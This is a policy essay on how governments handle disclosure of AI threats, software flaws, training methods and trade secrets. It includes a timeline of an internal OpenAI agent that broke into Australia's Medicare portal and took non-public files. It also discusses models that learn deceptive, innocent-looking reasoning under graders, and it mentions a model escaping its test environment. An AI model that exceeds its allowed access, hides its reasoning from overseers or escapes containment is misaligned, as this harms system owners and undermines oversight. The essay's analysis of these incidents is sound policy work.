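The US intelligence agencies released their yearly threat assessment on 18 March 2026 (ODNI, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). Because it covers threats of every kind, it discusses AI more broadly than the British paper does and gives less detail about cyberattacks. The agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", according to The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*. Kozlowskyj's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) interprets the document as treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power.

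That may help a legislator decide how much to spend on research, but it is of little use to a hospital. The British judgement that attackers will exploit published flaws faster at least gives the hospital a reason to install updates sooner.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that the American assessment discusses AI in combat and economic competition but omits disinformation. The NCSC also left out influence operations, but told readers so. An agency should always disclose such omissions, because readers may otherwise assume that it looked at the threat and found it small.

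The National Interest (2026) praised the American document's analysis of the cyber landscape but criticised its hedging about specific cyber operations that adversaries are carrying out now. Such hedging is reasonable in a yearly public assessment, and the companies at risk can learn about current operations from technical alerts instead.

### When the government wants to keep the flaw

An agency that also spies may prefer to leave a flaw open and use it. The American procedure for this choice is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the interests of different agencies. Until 2010 the director of the NSA decided alone, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. The White House published a charter for the process in November 2017, which sets out these steps:

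1. An agency that obtains a new flaw, unknown to the public, sends it to the secretariat, which the NSA runs. The agency recommends either disclosing the flaw or keeping it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day.
3. Agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
4. If one objects, they have seven working days to settle the matter among themselves. If they can't, it goes to the Equities Review Board, on which ten departments and agencies sit. They include Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security as well as Defense and the CIA.
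5. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the maker should hear within seven working days where possible. If it is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders every year.

The board first considers defence, asking how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. It weighs this against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and asks whether another method would do the same job. It also considers how relations with companies and allies would change if they learned that the government had known about the flaw. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding reason for secrecy.

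In a White House post, Rob Joyce, then the cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some flaws secret. He argued that the government needs some way to act against extremely capable opponents whom it might otherwise never detect.

Schneier (2014) argues in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that the government should lean towards disclosing software flaws because other people tend to find the same ones. Two researchers independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for two years. A 2017 RAND study of a private collection of flaws was more favourable to secrecy. It estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such a collection in a year, which gives them about a 25% chance of finding a particular flaw within five years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 20%, the five-year chance would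 be about 67%. A yearly review is probably too slow now, and the board should also reconsider which flaws it keeps secret whenever a much better hacking model appears.

Information the government withholds can also leak. The Century Foundation says criminals and foreign spies benefited when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack used one of these tools against millions of machines and severely disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, so slow updating was also to blame. But users would have had years to install the fix if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

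Outsiders can't judge how well the board balances these risks. New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed the charter in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) but called the process "highly secretive". The NSA runs the secretariat despite its interest in keeping flaws secret. The charter also allows agreements with private sellers or foreign partners to limit disclosure, so an agency could buy a flaw on terms that stop it from ever telling the product's maker.

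Fortune (2016) reported researcher Jason Healey's estimate that the NSA held dozens of undisclosed software flaws, far fewer than his audience of hackers had guessed. The first official figures, for 2023, showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws, ten of which it had kept secret after an earlier review, but not how many it still held. If the government published that number, opponents would learn almost nothing about which software to check, and Congress could see whether the collection was growing.

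### Where the AI clearinghouse fits

The June 2026 order that created the classified benchmarks also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. The White House (2026) launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the clearinghouse checks AI-generated reports and removes duplicates. Suitable reports then enter CISA's existing system for telling software makers about flaws.

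The clearinghouse therefore exists to get flaws repaired, while the government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to allow a repair. The two could overlap when the government finds a flaw itself. Under the order, the clearinghouse is to discover flaws as well as receive them, and officials said it would use models including Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. But the text in the Federal Register doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, so it's unclear whether the board could keep such a flaw secret.

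A company that reports a flaw may also wonder whether the NSA will use it before the repair. CISA says its disclosure programme still follows established standards, which is some reassurance. The government could also publicly promise never to withhold a flaw that someone reports for repair. It would give up little by doing so, because it could still withhold flaws it finds elsewhere.

The database needs to stay secret. Katie Moussouris, an expert on vulnerability disclosure, warns in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that a central store of unrepaired flaws is an attractive target. She also wants the government to measure repair rates and times from the start, so that people can tell whether the programme helps. Officials could publish both figures without identifying any unrepaired flaws.

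By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious flaws that Mythos found, and the software's maintainers had repaired only 75 (14%), according to *Policy Pulse*. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Many researchers publish a flaw after 90 days, whether or not a repair exists, to put pressure on the maker. That rule works less well when volunteers receive more reports than they can handle, because many flaws would become public before anyone had time to fix them.

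### Conclusions without methods

Biologists have faced a harder version of this problem, because a new virus cannot be fixed with a software update. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between laboratory mammals. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish them.

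In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods or any other details that would let someone repeat the work. This is very close to what people commonly recommend for AI. The board's recommendation wasn't binding, but the journals delayed publication while officials looked for a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

They didn't find a workable way to share the full papers only with qualified flu researchers and health officials. Somebody would have had to decide who in the world qualified, and how to stop them from passing the papers on. Export controls and freedom-of-information law made this harder. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because the details could help countries watch for dangerous strains in nature.

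The board met again in March to consider revised papers and new information about risks and benefits. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing the second paper, complained that the organisers had arranged the meeting to favour publication.

The revised papers also made the viruses look less dangerous than board members had first thought, so the board's change of answer does not by itself show that partial release failed. If the original papers had come with a working system for sharing the methods, the board might have kept to its first answer.

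The dispute shows that partial release depends on a private channel for sharing the withheld details with those who need them. Without one, the people who watch for outbreaks lose the details along with everyone else. An agency that plans to publish AI threats in general terms should set up this channel, and list who qualifies for it, before it has an urgent warning to send.

Under the first recommendation, other laboratories would also learn that the experiment had worked, which can save a skilled laboratory years of doubt even without instructions. For most AI threats, revealing that an attack is possible adds little risk, since attackers already know that models can find flaws.

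### The Medicare portal: 97 days from breach to warning

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, working without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching Australian medical spending.

It broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and texts that a minister released in November to reconstruct much of what followed. The table uses Australian dates, so the breach falls on 19 June rather than 18 June.

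| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal, and the government doesn't notice. | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident. | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the national cyber centre. | 88 |
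| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out. | 92 |
| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details. | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public. | 97 |

During the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. It found out while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face breach. Better monitoring would have helped, but nobody was withholding a warning.

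The next 29 days are the hardest to defend. OpenAI attributed them to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Checking facts is a good reason to delay a public report, since a false alarm about health records could frighten millions of people, but it doesn't justify delaying a private message to the server's owner, who could have checked the facts faster than OpenAI. The message would not have helped attackers, and during the delay anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

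On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that the Medicare breach wasn't among them, and that the framework puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track". A slower track for public reports is sensible while a flaw may still be unfixed, but it should come with a faster track for private ones.

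The Australian government caused some of the delay. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and the agency waited a week and a half after reading the email before asking OpenAI for details. Information Age reports that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. They had a security reason to control the timing, because an early announcement could have drawn attackers to the portal. But governments also like to present their own bad news, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason mattered more.

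The delay doesn't seem to have exposed any patients. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached their records, and Albanese said there was no sign of a wider compromise, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The delay more clearly disadvantaged other organisations with similar public portals, which could have searched their own logs for AI agents in August but had no reason to.

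The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has a better timetable. Since 11 September 2026, makers of digital products have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after the repair. The Act wouldn't have covered OpenAI's agent on an Australian server, but under a similar rule for AI developers, Services Australia would have had a short and possibly incomplete warning by 13 August, four weeks before the email arrived.

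## Withholding algorithms and development techniques

Once a training method is published, a government cannot remove it from other researchers' knowledge. Other developers can use it for every later model, and there is no equivalent of the patch a software maker can issue for a published flaw.

People who favour openness about AI often make an exception for development details, mainly because these details help other developers build a dangerous model but don't help potential victims defend against it. If an official announces that a model took over a simulated company network, other developers learn that such a model is possible. Explaining how it was trained would also show them how to build one. A hospital gains nothing from that explanation, because it defends itself by updating its software, not by training a model.

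Methods can also keep their value longer than weights. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) estimates that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 falls about fourfold each year, thanks to better algorithms and chips. Someone who steals weights saves only the cost of training an equivalent model, so weights worth $100 million today would be worth about $25 million in a year and $6 million in two. A method that cuts training costs by a fifth saves $20 million on a $100 million run and $200 million on a $1 billion run. It loses its value when a better method replaces it or when every rival has it.

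### What a year's lead in methods is worth

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model. It compared how well about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. The computing power needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction each year.

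A later estimate is higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single capability score. They looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training recipe, and measured how much the score rises with computing power alone. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better methods. If *k* is the rise in score for each unit of the natural logarithm of computing power, and Δ*b* is the yearly rise at constant computing power, the yearly saving is

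**e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6**

This figure is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no saving) to 50. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4 and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20, and the researchers don't know why the two differ so much.

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on computing power for a training run with the newest methods. The table shows what a rival would pay to train an equally capable model with methods that were a year or four months out of date.

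| Estimate | Yearly saving | Rival's cost, one year behind | Rival's cost, four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, low end | 1.8 times | $180 million | $122 million |
| The same, central estimate | 3 times | $300 million | $144 million |
| The same, high end | 5.3 times | $530 million | $174 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, low end | 1 time | $100 million | $100 million |
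| The same, central estimate | 6 times | $600 million | $182 million |
| The same, high end | 50 times | $5 billion | $368 million |

The calculation assumes that:

- both developers pay the same price for computing power and have equally good data
- the cost covers only the final run, without experiments or salaries
- the rival has discovered nothing itself since its methods were current
- methods save the same proportion at every scale.

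A training run that takes three months with the newest methods would take nine or eighteen months on the same chips with methods a year old. A rival under export controls may not be able to make up the difference by buying three or six times as many chips. Leaked methods could therefore undo part of what export controls achieve.

But $200 million or $500 million is too high an estimate of what one developer's secrets are worth, because both studies measure the progress of the whole field, including methods that researchers published and rivals found for themselves.

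The savings also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the innovations it tested cut the computing power needed by a factor of only about 7.9 at a very small scale, and by much more at large scales. At 2023 computing levels, it attributed 72% of the gains (measured logarithmically) to the move from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Google's researchers published the transformer, and its subsidiary DeepMind published the improved balance between model size and data.

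Most years bring small improvements and a few bring a very large one, so an official can learn little about a particular method from the average. Rival companies and states gain more from a frontier method than criminals do, because they are more likely to be able to afford a frontier training run.

### How long a method stays secret

Companies haven't protected their methods especially well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that at least two frontier developers have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that there are probably many more undisclosed cases. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* mentions a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of its designs, and a former Google employee charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. The *AI 2040* plan guessed that 14%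 of algorithmic progress would leak even if researchers had to work in confinement.

Rivals can also discover a method independently. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 data, the ten best models scored within about 0.2 points of each other, and the leading score rises by 0.55 points a year. That puts the ten within roughly four months of each other, although some developers may have kept up by spending more rather than by finding the same methods.

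News of a new capability can help rivals reproduce it sooner by showing them which approach to try. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, but kept the details private. Four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training method. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so the announcement may not fully explain how soon R1 followed. Still, every model that set a new record in the 2025 data after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

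A rival may not need a withheld method, because it can train its own model on the answers of a better one. This technique is called distillation, and anyone with access to a released model can collect its answers.

People who favour secrecy can reply that a delay is worth having even if the secret eventually gets out. If better methods cut costs to a third each year, keeping a method from a rival for eight months roughly doubles what the rival must spend to match the leader today. Theft also spreads a method less widely than publication does, because only the thief gets it.

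This reply is good for a method that would otherwise stay secret for a year, but much weaker for one that several companies will find in four months, because a rival can wait. Models that help with AI research will probably shorten the wait further. An official should therefore estimate how long each method would stay secret, as they would for a flaw or an attack log, rather than assume that every algorithm deserves the same protection.

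### What safety researchers lose

Suppose a new training method makes models more likely to deceive their users. If the developer keeps the method secret, outside researchers can test only the finished model. They may notice the deception, but they can't tell what caused it or whether the next model will have the same problem. Only the developer's staff can investigate the method, and the developer may not want them to find a problem.

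One solution is to publish safety methods, which make a model's behaviour easier to predict, control or check, and withhold capability methods, which produce a more capable model from the same money, data and computing power. But some techniques do both. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly from safety research. It also helped turn programs that only continued a text into useful assistants.

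A practical test is whether a developer that cared nothing about safety would still want to copy the technique. Such a developer would have little use for a tool that detects when a model is lying to its testers, so publishing the tool would help it very little. It would want a technique that makes a model follow complicated instructions better. Before publishing a technique like that, the official has to weigh the help to careless developers against the chance that it would also make their models safer.

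The test doesn't work for every safeguard. The exact rules of a filter that blocks questions about viruses wouldn't help a rival build a better model, but they could help someone get past the filter.

Testers also need some facts about training to judge a finished model. They need to know what the training rewarded, because a model rewarded only for finishing tasks may have learned to ignore restrictions that slow it down. They also need to know whether the graders, the people or programs that score a model's work during training, could see its written reasoning. If graders marked the model down for suspicious reasoning, it may have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and behave just as badly. The absence of signs of deception in that reasoning would then be much weaker evidence that the model is honest.

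Regulators need other facts about development. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that many rules use the amount of computing power in training as a rough measure of a model's capability. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with a sixth of the computing power. Caputo wants regulators to monitor new algorithms as well, which they can do without publishing them.

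Developers may object that disclosing any fact about training could help a rival, and outsiders have trouble checking this. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the difficulty for software in general: nobody can tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without examining it, and disclosing it for that purpose could end its secrecy. But the objection is implausible for some facts. For example, a one-sentence statement that the graders could not see the model's reasoning wouldn't save a competitor a day's work.

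### The Smyth Report

The US government faced a much harder version of this decision in 1945. On 11 August, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an account of how it had developed the atomic bomb. The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written it at the request of General Leslie Groves, who ran the project.

Smyth and the military had different reasons for publishing the report. In the preface to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth wrote that citizens could make wise decisions about national policy only if they were informed. He addressed scientists and engineers, who could explain the bomb to everyone else. The military expected releasing some information to make the rest easier to keep secret, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. Thousands of people were about to leave the project, and the report showed them how much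 they could say. Groves warned in his foreword that anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to Groves, wrote rules for what could appear. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, reproduces them. They fall into three groups, each with two alternatives:

1. The information was important for understanding the project as a whole, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
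2. Competent scientists already knew it, or they could work it out from what they knew and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

Quist says that information had to meet one condition in each group. The original wording has "or" between the second and third groups, so it could also mean that information had to meet a condition in only one of those two. Either way, the report left out how to build a bomb.

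These rules were rather sensible because they took into account what readers would gain, what they already knew and how soon they could find out the rest. They also took into account that Hiroshima had shown every physicist that an atomic bomb could be built.

In *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, Wellerstein (2012) uses Smyth's letters to trace what the censors removed, and concludes that the report leaves out more than it includes. The censors cut the work on the weapon's mechanism, including implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. They also cut the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Smyth himself left out nearly all numerical constants. Basic nuclear physics stayed in. The report gives two paragraphs to Hanford, the site that produced the plutonium, which had used a fifth of the project's resources.

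Groves wanted to leave out the metallurgy because an average scientist couldn't do such work without materials that were hard to get. Smyth wasn't sure how to apply this criterion, but ordinary scientists lost little by not having the information, and the few people who could use it included foreign governments. The engineering of very large training runs is similar. A method for keeping 100,000 chips working together would be very valuable to a rival developer but useless to a university with a hundred chips.

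The Soviet Union had a Russian translation of the report ready to print by mid-November 1945 and published about 30,000 copies early the next year. Historians of the Soviet bomb project have found that its scientists consulted the report when they ran into some obstacles. The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt thought the report's details would be invaluable to any country starting such work, because they showed which lines of research could succeed and which couldn't. Groves had thought the broad outline wasn't worth hiding because it was so easy to learn from newspapers. Critics answered that the outline was the hard part to know in advance, and that anyone who followed it would discover the details.

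The first edition of the report mentioned that an unexpected by-product of the nuclear reaction had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Groves had the sentence removed from the next American edition. The Soviet translators worked mainly from that later edition but included the missing sentence, so they had evidently compared the two. They probably inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

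It's hard to say how much time the report saved the Soviet Union, because Soviet intelligence also had sources inside the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos. Fuchs could describe implosion, which the report omitted. Goldschmidt thought publishing the report was wise on balance, since complete silence would have led to more leaks. Lewis Strauss, a member of the commission that took over the atomic programme, called it a serious breach of security.

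The report's most useful lesson for AI is that there is a level of detail between a capability and a method, which is the general approach that worked. An official can say that a model has become much better at mathematics without saying whether the improvement came from longer reasoning, a new design or better data. Rivals who learned the approach would know which experiments to run first, as they did with o1. The common answer doesn't mention this level, and an official who publishes a capability "in general terms" could easily reveal the approach by accident.

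### Which methods to classify

In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy for releasing more of the project's information. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, which included Robert Oppenheimer, accepted that there were probably good reasons to keep much of it secret if war was likely within five or ten years. But they thought doing so would weaken the country "disastrously" in about twenty years. According to Quist, the scientists who reviewed documents the following year went further, writing that facts of nature can't stay classified for long and that trying to hide them even for a year or two harms the nation.

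These people were all scientists, who tend to like publishing. Their argument also applies better to facts of nature than to engineering. Any good laboratory can measure how a nucleus splits, but a rival may need years of expensive mistakes to reproduce the hundreds of small choices that make a large training run work.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that governments should be able to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They think a halt may require restrictions on publishing high-risk algorithmic secrets, and that companies probably neglect the security of these secrets more than the security of model weights. Restricting publication fits their aim, because a halt that relies on controlling chips becomes harder to enforce whenever a new method lets people do more with fewer chips. Someone who doesn't expect such a halt has less reason to accept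 the harm these restrictions would do to research.

Without one, there is a good case for limiting classification to a few methods. A broad rule would cover thousands of researchers, many of whom use ideas that rivals already have, and officials would spend their time guarding minor improvements instead of the rare large ones. Extending a born-secret rule to AI would also raise the constitutional problems that Mark and Scher acknowledged.

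An agency that wants to classify a method it is legally able to classify should have to show that:

- the method saves a large amount of computing power or makes a dangerous new capability possible, with an estimate of how much
- competent outsiders don't know it and couldn't infer it from a released model
- rivals are unlikely to find it during the proposed period of secrecy
- withholding it won't hide a danger in models that people already use.

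The secrecy should end after perhaps six months unless the agency can show all of this again, because the leading developers are only a few months apart.

### Sorting development facts

Most facts about how AI is developed belong to companies, so an official needs a broader system than classification. In the table, "publish" means anyone may read the fact. "Restrict" means regulators, cleared officials and vetted researchers may read it if they need it. "Secret" means only the people who work with it may read it, whether or not the government has formally classified it.

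| Development fact | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What the training rewarded, in general terms | Publish | Users need it to judge how the model may misbehave, and it isn't a recipe. |
| Whether graders saw the model's reasoning | Publish | Testers need it to interpret that reasoning, and rivals gain almost nothing. |
| Methods for detecting deception or other dangerous behaviour | Publish | Every developer can use them to make its models safer. |
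| Methods that researchers have already published | Publish | Secrecy would only inconvenience honest readers. |
| Computing power used in training | Publish a rounded figure | It helps people forecast progress. An exact figure could reveal how efficient the methods are. |
| The general approach behind a new capability | Restrict until rivals know it | Regulators need to see where progress comes from, but it tells rivals which experiments to try. |
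| Safety methods that also raise capability | Restrict at first | Outside researchers can check whether the safety benefit justifies publication. |
| Exact rules of filters against misuse | Restrict | Testers need them, and so would people trying to get past the filters. |
| An unpublished design or training recipe with large savings | Secret | A rival could use it for every later model. |
| Settings and engineering for very large runs | Secret | Few honest readers could use them, and well-funded rivals could. |

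If a secret training method turns out to have a dangerous side effect, the developer should tell regulators immediately, and the public too if people are already using a model trained with it. The developer can warn users that "this training method sometimes teaches models to hide their mistakes" without disclosing how the method works, and users can act on that warning.

The general approach to building a model is the hardest item to decide whether to publish or withhold. The restriction should end once a company sells the model, because rivals can then often guess the approach from how the model behaves. Before then, an official preparing a capability report should ask someone who builds models to read the draft, since a phrase such as "after longer reasoning" may reveal the approach without other readers noticing.

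## Protecting commercial secrets while informing legislators

A legislator who wants to know whether a training method has a dangerous side effect usually depends on the developer to tell a regulator and on the regulator to pass the information on. A developer that expects its methods to appear in a published report will tell the regulator as little as it can.

This is an obvious problem for voluntary testing, and legal duties help less than one might expect. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) notes that xAI complied by publishing a document that describes its practices only in cursory terms. Such a document contains little that a company would need to redact.

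Companies will tell regulators more if the regulators can keep it confidential. But companies can also call a fact a commercial secret because it is embarrassing, so officials need a way to tell which secrecy claims are sound.

### When a secrecy claim is sound

American and European laws define trade secrets in much the same way. The information must be valuable because others don't know it, and the owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. If the leading developers all know about a technique, publishing it does each of them very little commercial harm and informs legislators and customers. An official can look for evidence that they do in research papers, statements to investors and what rivals have disclosed about themselves.

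*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas". These include how companies acquire data, handle safety and security, and test models before release, and what happens to users afterwards. Disclosure in some of these areas would help rivals much more than in others. A detailed data recipe could save a rival millions of dollars, but knowing that a company spent only three days on safety tests wouldn't help anyone build a model.

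The official should also ask how publication would cost the company money. Suppose a developer objects to a report that its model failed 40 of 100 safety tests. The developer may well lose customers, but only because they learned something true about the product. That isn't a trade-secret harm, because no rival has copied anything.

A valid claim of commercial secrecy may cover only part of a sentence. For example, if a report named the three hospitals whose records a developer used to train a model, a rival could approach the same hospitals. The official could publish that the developer used licensed medical records and leave out the names.

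Companies know better than officials what their information is worth, so officials will sometimes have to take a company's word that it should stay secret. A reasonable rule would require the company to explain in writing what a rival would do with the information, and let the claim to secrecy lapse after a fixed period unless the company renews it.

### What the law protects

In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. For 45 years, when companies were required to submit information, courts generally let agencies withhold it under this exemption only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in future.

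The Supreme Court rejected the requirement of competitive harm in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop took in food stamps. The court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it with an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether the assurance is necessary.

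An agency can help make a document secret by promising secrecy. But a 2016 law requires agencies to foresee harm from releasing information before they withhold it, unless another law forbids the release. Judges haven't settled how much harm an agency must foresee to withhold commercial information.

The Trade Secrets Act is one law that can forbid release. A federal employee who discloses a company's confidential information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and lose their job. Courts have read the Act as covering about the same information as Exemption 4, so an official who concludes that the exemption applies usually can't publish the document, even if it would be useful to the public. Congress can authorise publication by statute, which is one reason the wording of new AI laws matters.

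Results that the government produces itself are easier to publish. A score that CAISI measures isn't obtained from the developer, although it could still reveal something the developer supplied. In the lawsuit over the secret testing framework, agencies claimed that the exemption for commercial secrets covered even messages they had written, which named partners from companies' customer lists.

Before a test, an official should agree with the developer on which results will be public, because a blanket promise of confidentiality is hard to take back.

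British law relies more on weighing harm. Section 43 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers trade secrets and information whose release would, or would be likely to, prejudice someone's commercial interests. It is subject to the same public-interest test as the exemption for defence information. Section 41 covers information that someone else supplied in confidence, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that a court would act on. This exemption is absolute, but a court would consider the public interest when deciding whether there was a breach. UK AISI would probably have to rely on section 43 to withhold its own scores, and could use section 41 for a developer's internal documents.

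Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. It also requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, which is sensible because it limits what they could leak. The article doesn't stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so a regulator could warn the public about a dangerous model even if its developer objected. However, it doesn't specify how much of a trade secret such a warning may reveal.

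### Who receives what in Europe

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide different documents to different readers. The AI Office can request technical documentation covering a model's design, training methods, data, computing power and test results. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the office.

Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents about what the model can do, where it falls short and how to integrate it. A rival could become a customer, so a developer has to assume that its competitors will see anything in these documents. The Act allows the developer to leave out trade secrets.

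The Commission's template for the public summary of training data asks for the main data collections and the most heavily used websites, but not the exact proportions of each. A copyright owner can learn from the summary whether a developer probably used their site, but a rival would still have to work out the proportions.

This division is rather good because each group receives facts it can use. But the Act doesn't provide documents specifically for legislators, so a member of the European Parliament who wants to know about a particular model's training has little more than the public summary.

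### Redactions and incident reports in California

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, they must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for it permits.

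A good description of a redaction might be "we removed two paragraphs on training data because rivals could copy the mixture". Readers would know what was missing and could question the reason. The developer must keep the unredacted original for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state, so officials may be unable to compare it with the published version.

Incident reports go confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office may pass individual reports to the legislature after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. From 2027, it must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents every year.

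### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026. It would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, much as SB 53 does. Bullock points out that it would also have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents, which could have forced companies like xAI to write more.

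Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the sponsors split the draft into separate bills, and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, goes further than SB 53 in some ways. A developer that redacts a document must send the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy. The largest developers must also hire licensed outside reviewers and publish redacted versions of their reports. If a federal or state attorney general thinks a redaction in one of these reports is too broad, the under secretary must examine it within 30 days. Unfortunately, researchers and members of Congress can't start this procedure, though they are more likely than attorneys general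 to notice what is missing.

In other ways the bill is weaker or unclear:

- It allows redactions that protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A safety framework mostly describes such mechanisms, so a developer could try to redact most of it. A narrower clause could cover only details that would help someone get past a safeguard.
- It exempts the outside reviewers' reports from the Freedom of Information Act but has no such clause for incident reports. The government would have to fit those under an existing exemption, such as Exemption 4.
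- For the yearly compliance audit, one clause gives the under secretary only a redacted copy, while the general rule on redactions requires an unredacted one.

Lori Trahan's office quoted a supporter who said that a model's escape from its developer's test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Yet under the bill, a report of such an escape would go to the government confidentially, and Congress would receive only anonymised, aggregated information once a year.

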